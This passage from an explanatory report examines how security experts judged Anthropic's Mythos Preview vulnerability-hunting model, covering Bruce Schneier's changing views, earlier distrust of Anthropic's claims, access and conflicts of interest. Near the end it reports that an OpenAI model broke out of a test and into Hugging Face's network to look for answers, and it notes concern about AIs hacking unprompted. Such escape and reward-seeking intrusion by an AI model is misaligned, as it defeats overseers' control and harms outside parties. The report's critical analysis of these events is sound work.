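| Evans | A significant advance, mainly in exploits | The scale of the official response | None evident; spoke to people who had it | Sells code scanning |
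| Zalewski | A fundamental shift in tools | That more zero-days will change much for most companies | None evident | None evident |
| Schneier | The danger from AI hacking | That the model was unique | None evident | Reportedly advises AISLE |
| Gibson | A flood of flaws is likely | Little | None evident | None evident |
| Britton | A watershed in finding and exploiting flaws | Little | None evident | RunSafe sells software protection |
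| Anthony Grieco, Cisco | Faster searching and fewer false positives | That a newcomer can get the best from it | Early access | Sells security products; Cisco reportedly invests in Anthropic |
| Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks | Attackers will learn such models quickly | Little | Early access | Sells security products |

### Where does Schneier belong?

Both sides could quote Schneier, a cryptographer and one of the field's best-known writers. In his 13 April post, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he wrote that the launch was "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and that it had worked. He also wrote that everyone who was panicking was right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. He thought the change might have just happened, might have come six months earlier, or might be six months away.

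Four days later Schneier and David Lie published an essay on Schneier on Security that was less critical of Anthropic. They complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel", but thought the company was trying to act responsibly. Their main objection was that a private company was deciding whose software got protected first. They worried about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, which probably appeared less in Mythos Preview's training data. Outside experts in those fields might get much more out of the model than Anthropic's engineers, so they wanted academics and specialists to have access too.

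In May, Bruce Schneier called Mythos "both real, and marketing bullsh*t" in his title for an interview on Schneier on Security (*Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos*, 2026). The wording is ruder than in his essays, but the two points are the same. He sides with those alarmed about AI hacking in general, and with the skeptics on whether Anthropic's model was special.

### A history of distrust

Many skeptics had stopped taking Anthropic's claims on trust before Mythos Preview existed. In November 2025 the company reported what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign carried out largely by AI, and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Stack collected complaints that the report didn't name the attackers' hacking tools or include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as domain names and file hashes that other defenders can look for on their own networks.

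A security specialist who goes by djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit", because almost nothing in it was verifiable. Beaumont also faulted the missing technical detail. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. None of this showed that the campaign hadn't happened, but Anthropic could probably have shared more. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators in a similar report on suspected Chinese hackers using AI.

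The Stack also recalled an embarrassment from 2024, when Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed in a post that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in Clinton's example the model appeared to have hallucinated both the bug and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

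This record gave people good reason to want evidence in April, but it was a poor guide to whether the new claims were true. Opus's mistake in 2024 showed little about Mythos Preview, a much newer model, especially once maintainers had confirmed some of Mythos Preview's findings. Anthropic also had a better reason for secrecy this time, because details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers, unlike indicators from the espionage campaign, which defenders could have used.

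### Who got to use it?

Most of the critics had to base their arguments on documents. Evans relied partly on conversations with people who had early access, which persuaded him that Anthropic's totals were at least roughly right. Stenberg judged the model from one scan that someone else ran.

Cyber Daily, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private Discord channel gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview by guessing its online location from Anthropic's naming format, which a breach at the AI training company Mercor had revealed. A few hobbyists could therefore use the model while many well-known researchers could not.

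Access to Mythos Preview seems to have made people more likely to accept its capabilities, but not necessarily to share the alarm about them. Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI* reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing such dangers, said his team knew within hours that the model was different. The unnamed researcher who spoke to Reuters had also used it and thought it was an improvement, but still considered fixing flaws the harder problem. People with access weren't a random sample, since Anthropic had chosen most of them.

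### Tracking criminals and hunting bugs

Specialty also affected what people noticed. People who investigate break-ins, as Hutchins's colleagues do, mostly see phishing, stolen passwords and old flaws, so they may not notice a new ability until criminals use it. Exploit writers can see that a model has done in hours what would have taken an expert weeks, but they may overestimate how soon criminals will use that ability.

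Thomas Ptacek, one of the hosts who interviewed Zalewski, gave the best argument for taking bug-hunters seriously. His example was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form such as a login page. Once researchers publicised the technique, many systems that had been hard to break into became easy targets within a couple of months. He thought AI might produce more sudden changes like this by letting many more people do research that only a small elite had time for.

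Zalewski replied that the flaws he had seen AI find so far were of known kinds and in the usual places. He also thought defenders now had better tools for quickly eliminating a new kind of flaw. Neither could prove his case, because they were arguing about techniques that nobody had discovered yet. Zalewski had spent decades hunting bugs but still sided with the people who track criminals, so specialty doesn't fully explain the split.

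Another host, who works on Chrome, worried mainly about the engineers who have to fix the bugs. If Chrome had one serious bug per thousand lines, its 20 million lines would contain 20,000. An AI that found ten a day would keep Chrome's developers busy for about five and a half years, even if no criminal exploited them.

Policymakers had another perspective because they take the blame for a rare disaster and may have to act before the evidence is clear, while a company's security team deals with ordinary break-ins every week. Reuters reported that officials in several countries had met with banks about Mythos and that the White House was weighing rules for new models.

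In June the US government went further and used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released it (Schneier, 2026, *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*). Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. Schneier thought this wouldn't help because the problem was the general trend in AI, not any one model.

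### Who stood to gain?

Anthropic had the most money at stake. Ottenheimer notes that the company filed confidentially to go public on 1 June, when investors valued it at close to a trillion dollars. In May, Schneier suggested on his blog, Schneier on Security, that hinting at a model's abilities without proving them was a good way to raise the company's valuation. He also thought the model was too expensive to offer to everyone, and that Anthropic was presenting the limited release as a virtue.

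The leaked draft did mention the cost, so safety was probably not the only reason for the restriction, but that doesn't affect whether the exploits worked. Exaggeration would also have been risky for Anthropic. Tangermann reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, warned that the company would have "a serious credibility problem" if the threats didn't materialise.

Ottenheimer pointed out that Google, Nvidia and Cisco were Anthropic's investors as well as its partners, and that JPMorgan was reportedly in talks to help sell Anthropic's shares. He concluded that the companies vouching for the model would profit from its success. But he also relied on a Cisco test of six models on 1.8 billion lines of code, which he read as showing that the results didn't depend on Mythos. If he read it correctly, Cisco published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic despite having invested in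 it.

AISLE had the opposite interest. According to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026), AISLE claims to be ten times as cost-efficient as Mythos. When the US government restricted access in June, Fort told readers they didn't need Mythos to secure their code. The rivalry isn't entirely clear-cut, since AISLE says that Fort once had a research role at Anthropic and that Jeff Dean, a senior Google scientist, is an investor in AISLE.

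Anthropic gains if Mythos Preview looks unique, and AISLE gains if it doesn't. These interests aren't enough to refute either company's claim, because then both companies would have to be wrong, which is impossible.

Only some parts of a claim depend on the interested party's word. FreeBSD and OpenSSL publish their own credits for reported flaws, so readers can check those without trusting Fort. But Fort chose which projects to compare, and Anthropic chose which successes to describe in April. The individual discoveries are therefore easier to trust than either party's general conclusion.

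Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, though it is unclear when any such role began. A third-party wiki page, *AISLE*, lists his testimonial on the company's homepage. *Bruce Schneier* (Bouček, 2026) describes a June event in Prague, co-hosted by AISLE, where Schneier spoke with one of the company's founders.

Schneier wrote in essays in April and May that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's results, and he didn't mention a connection to the company in any of them. A reader who knew of one would have had good reason to check the experiment, and would have found that he had overstated its results. But Schneier has been writing about AI hacking since 2021, so he probably didn't adopt his broader view to help AISLE.

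The same wiki page lists a testimonial from Stenberg. His verdict on the Mythos Preview scan is easier to check, because he explained why his team rejected four of the five reported vulnerabilities.

Alarm benefits companies that sell defences, including Britton's and Klarich's. Evans openly said that the trend had implications for Semgrep's product and that customers would probably need to spend more on this kind of security. When he told Reuters a month later that the response was overblown, he was arguing somewhat against his own interest, which makes him more persuasive but doesn't prove him right. Doubt may also benefit Expel, whose analysts watch for intruders, if customers decide they don't need a competitor's AI to defend against AI.

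Journalists have interests too. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* disclosed at the start that its author's fiancé worked at Anthropic. Disclosures like this let readers decide how carefully to check an article.

### Who changed their minds?

Schneier changed his mind about who had the short-term advantage. On 13 April he thought defenders did, because finding a flaw to fix it was easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it. By 14 May, exploiting seemed easier to him than fixing. He pointed out that many systems can't be patched and that people often don't patch the others, but he cited no new experiment. He still expected defenders to win in the end.

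By August Schneier sounded more worried, though mostly because of models other than Mythos Preview. In a speech at the hacker conference DEF CON, he said that AIs had become very good at finding and exploiting flaws, largely by themselves, and were improving "scarily fast". He was now especially concerned about AIs that hack without anyone asking them to. One of his examples was an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and into the AI company Hugging Face's network to look for the answers.

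The biggest change for Stenberg came before Anthropic's announcement. He had spent years complaining about worthless AI-written reports, and curl had closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. In *curl up 2026 summary*, he says the shift to "high quality chaos" happened around March. Willison (2026) quotes him on 3 April, four days before the announcement, saying that there was less slop, many of the reports were really good, and he was spending hours a day on them.

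Stenberg was already convinced that AI could find bugs because of the reports curl was getting, but the Mythos Preview scan in May didn't persuade him that the new model was much better. He was also lukewarm about Anthropic's free scanning service in the autumn. He found that its reports turned out to be ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities nearly twice as often as other vulnerability reports had earlier in the year.

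Fort came to rate Mythos more highly while promoting his own product. In April he emphasised that cheap models could recognise the bugs used to showcase Mythos. By the summer he wrote that Mythos was "almost certainly much more powerful" in general and that its exploit-writing was possibly "genuinely scary", but he still maintained that AISLE matched it at finding flaws. His later view fits the outside tests fairly well.

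Hutchins also became more careful. He dismissed the OpenBSD crash in April but conceded in May that there was probably an advance. By September he still hadn't joined the alarmed side.

Zalewski doesn't seem to have revised what he said in June. Gibson grew more confident between his April episodes because other experts agreed with him, not because of new tests. Some who had been alarmed grew less worried about a particular threat, as Palo Alto Networks and Sophos did in October when the PHP flaws caused less damage than they had feared.

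Ottenheimer was apparently unmoved. Late in the year, Ottenheimer's *AI Slop as a Service* mocked a speaker who said that anyone with a leading AI system could hack anyone's computer, and admitted seconds later that ordinary people had seen little effect.

Some of the open-source flaws turned out to be important, which was the test Beaumont set in April, but he doesn't appear to have said publicly whether they changed his mind.
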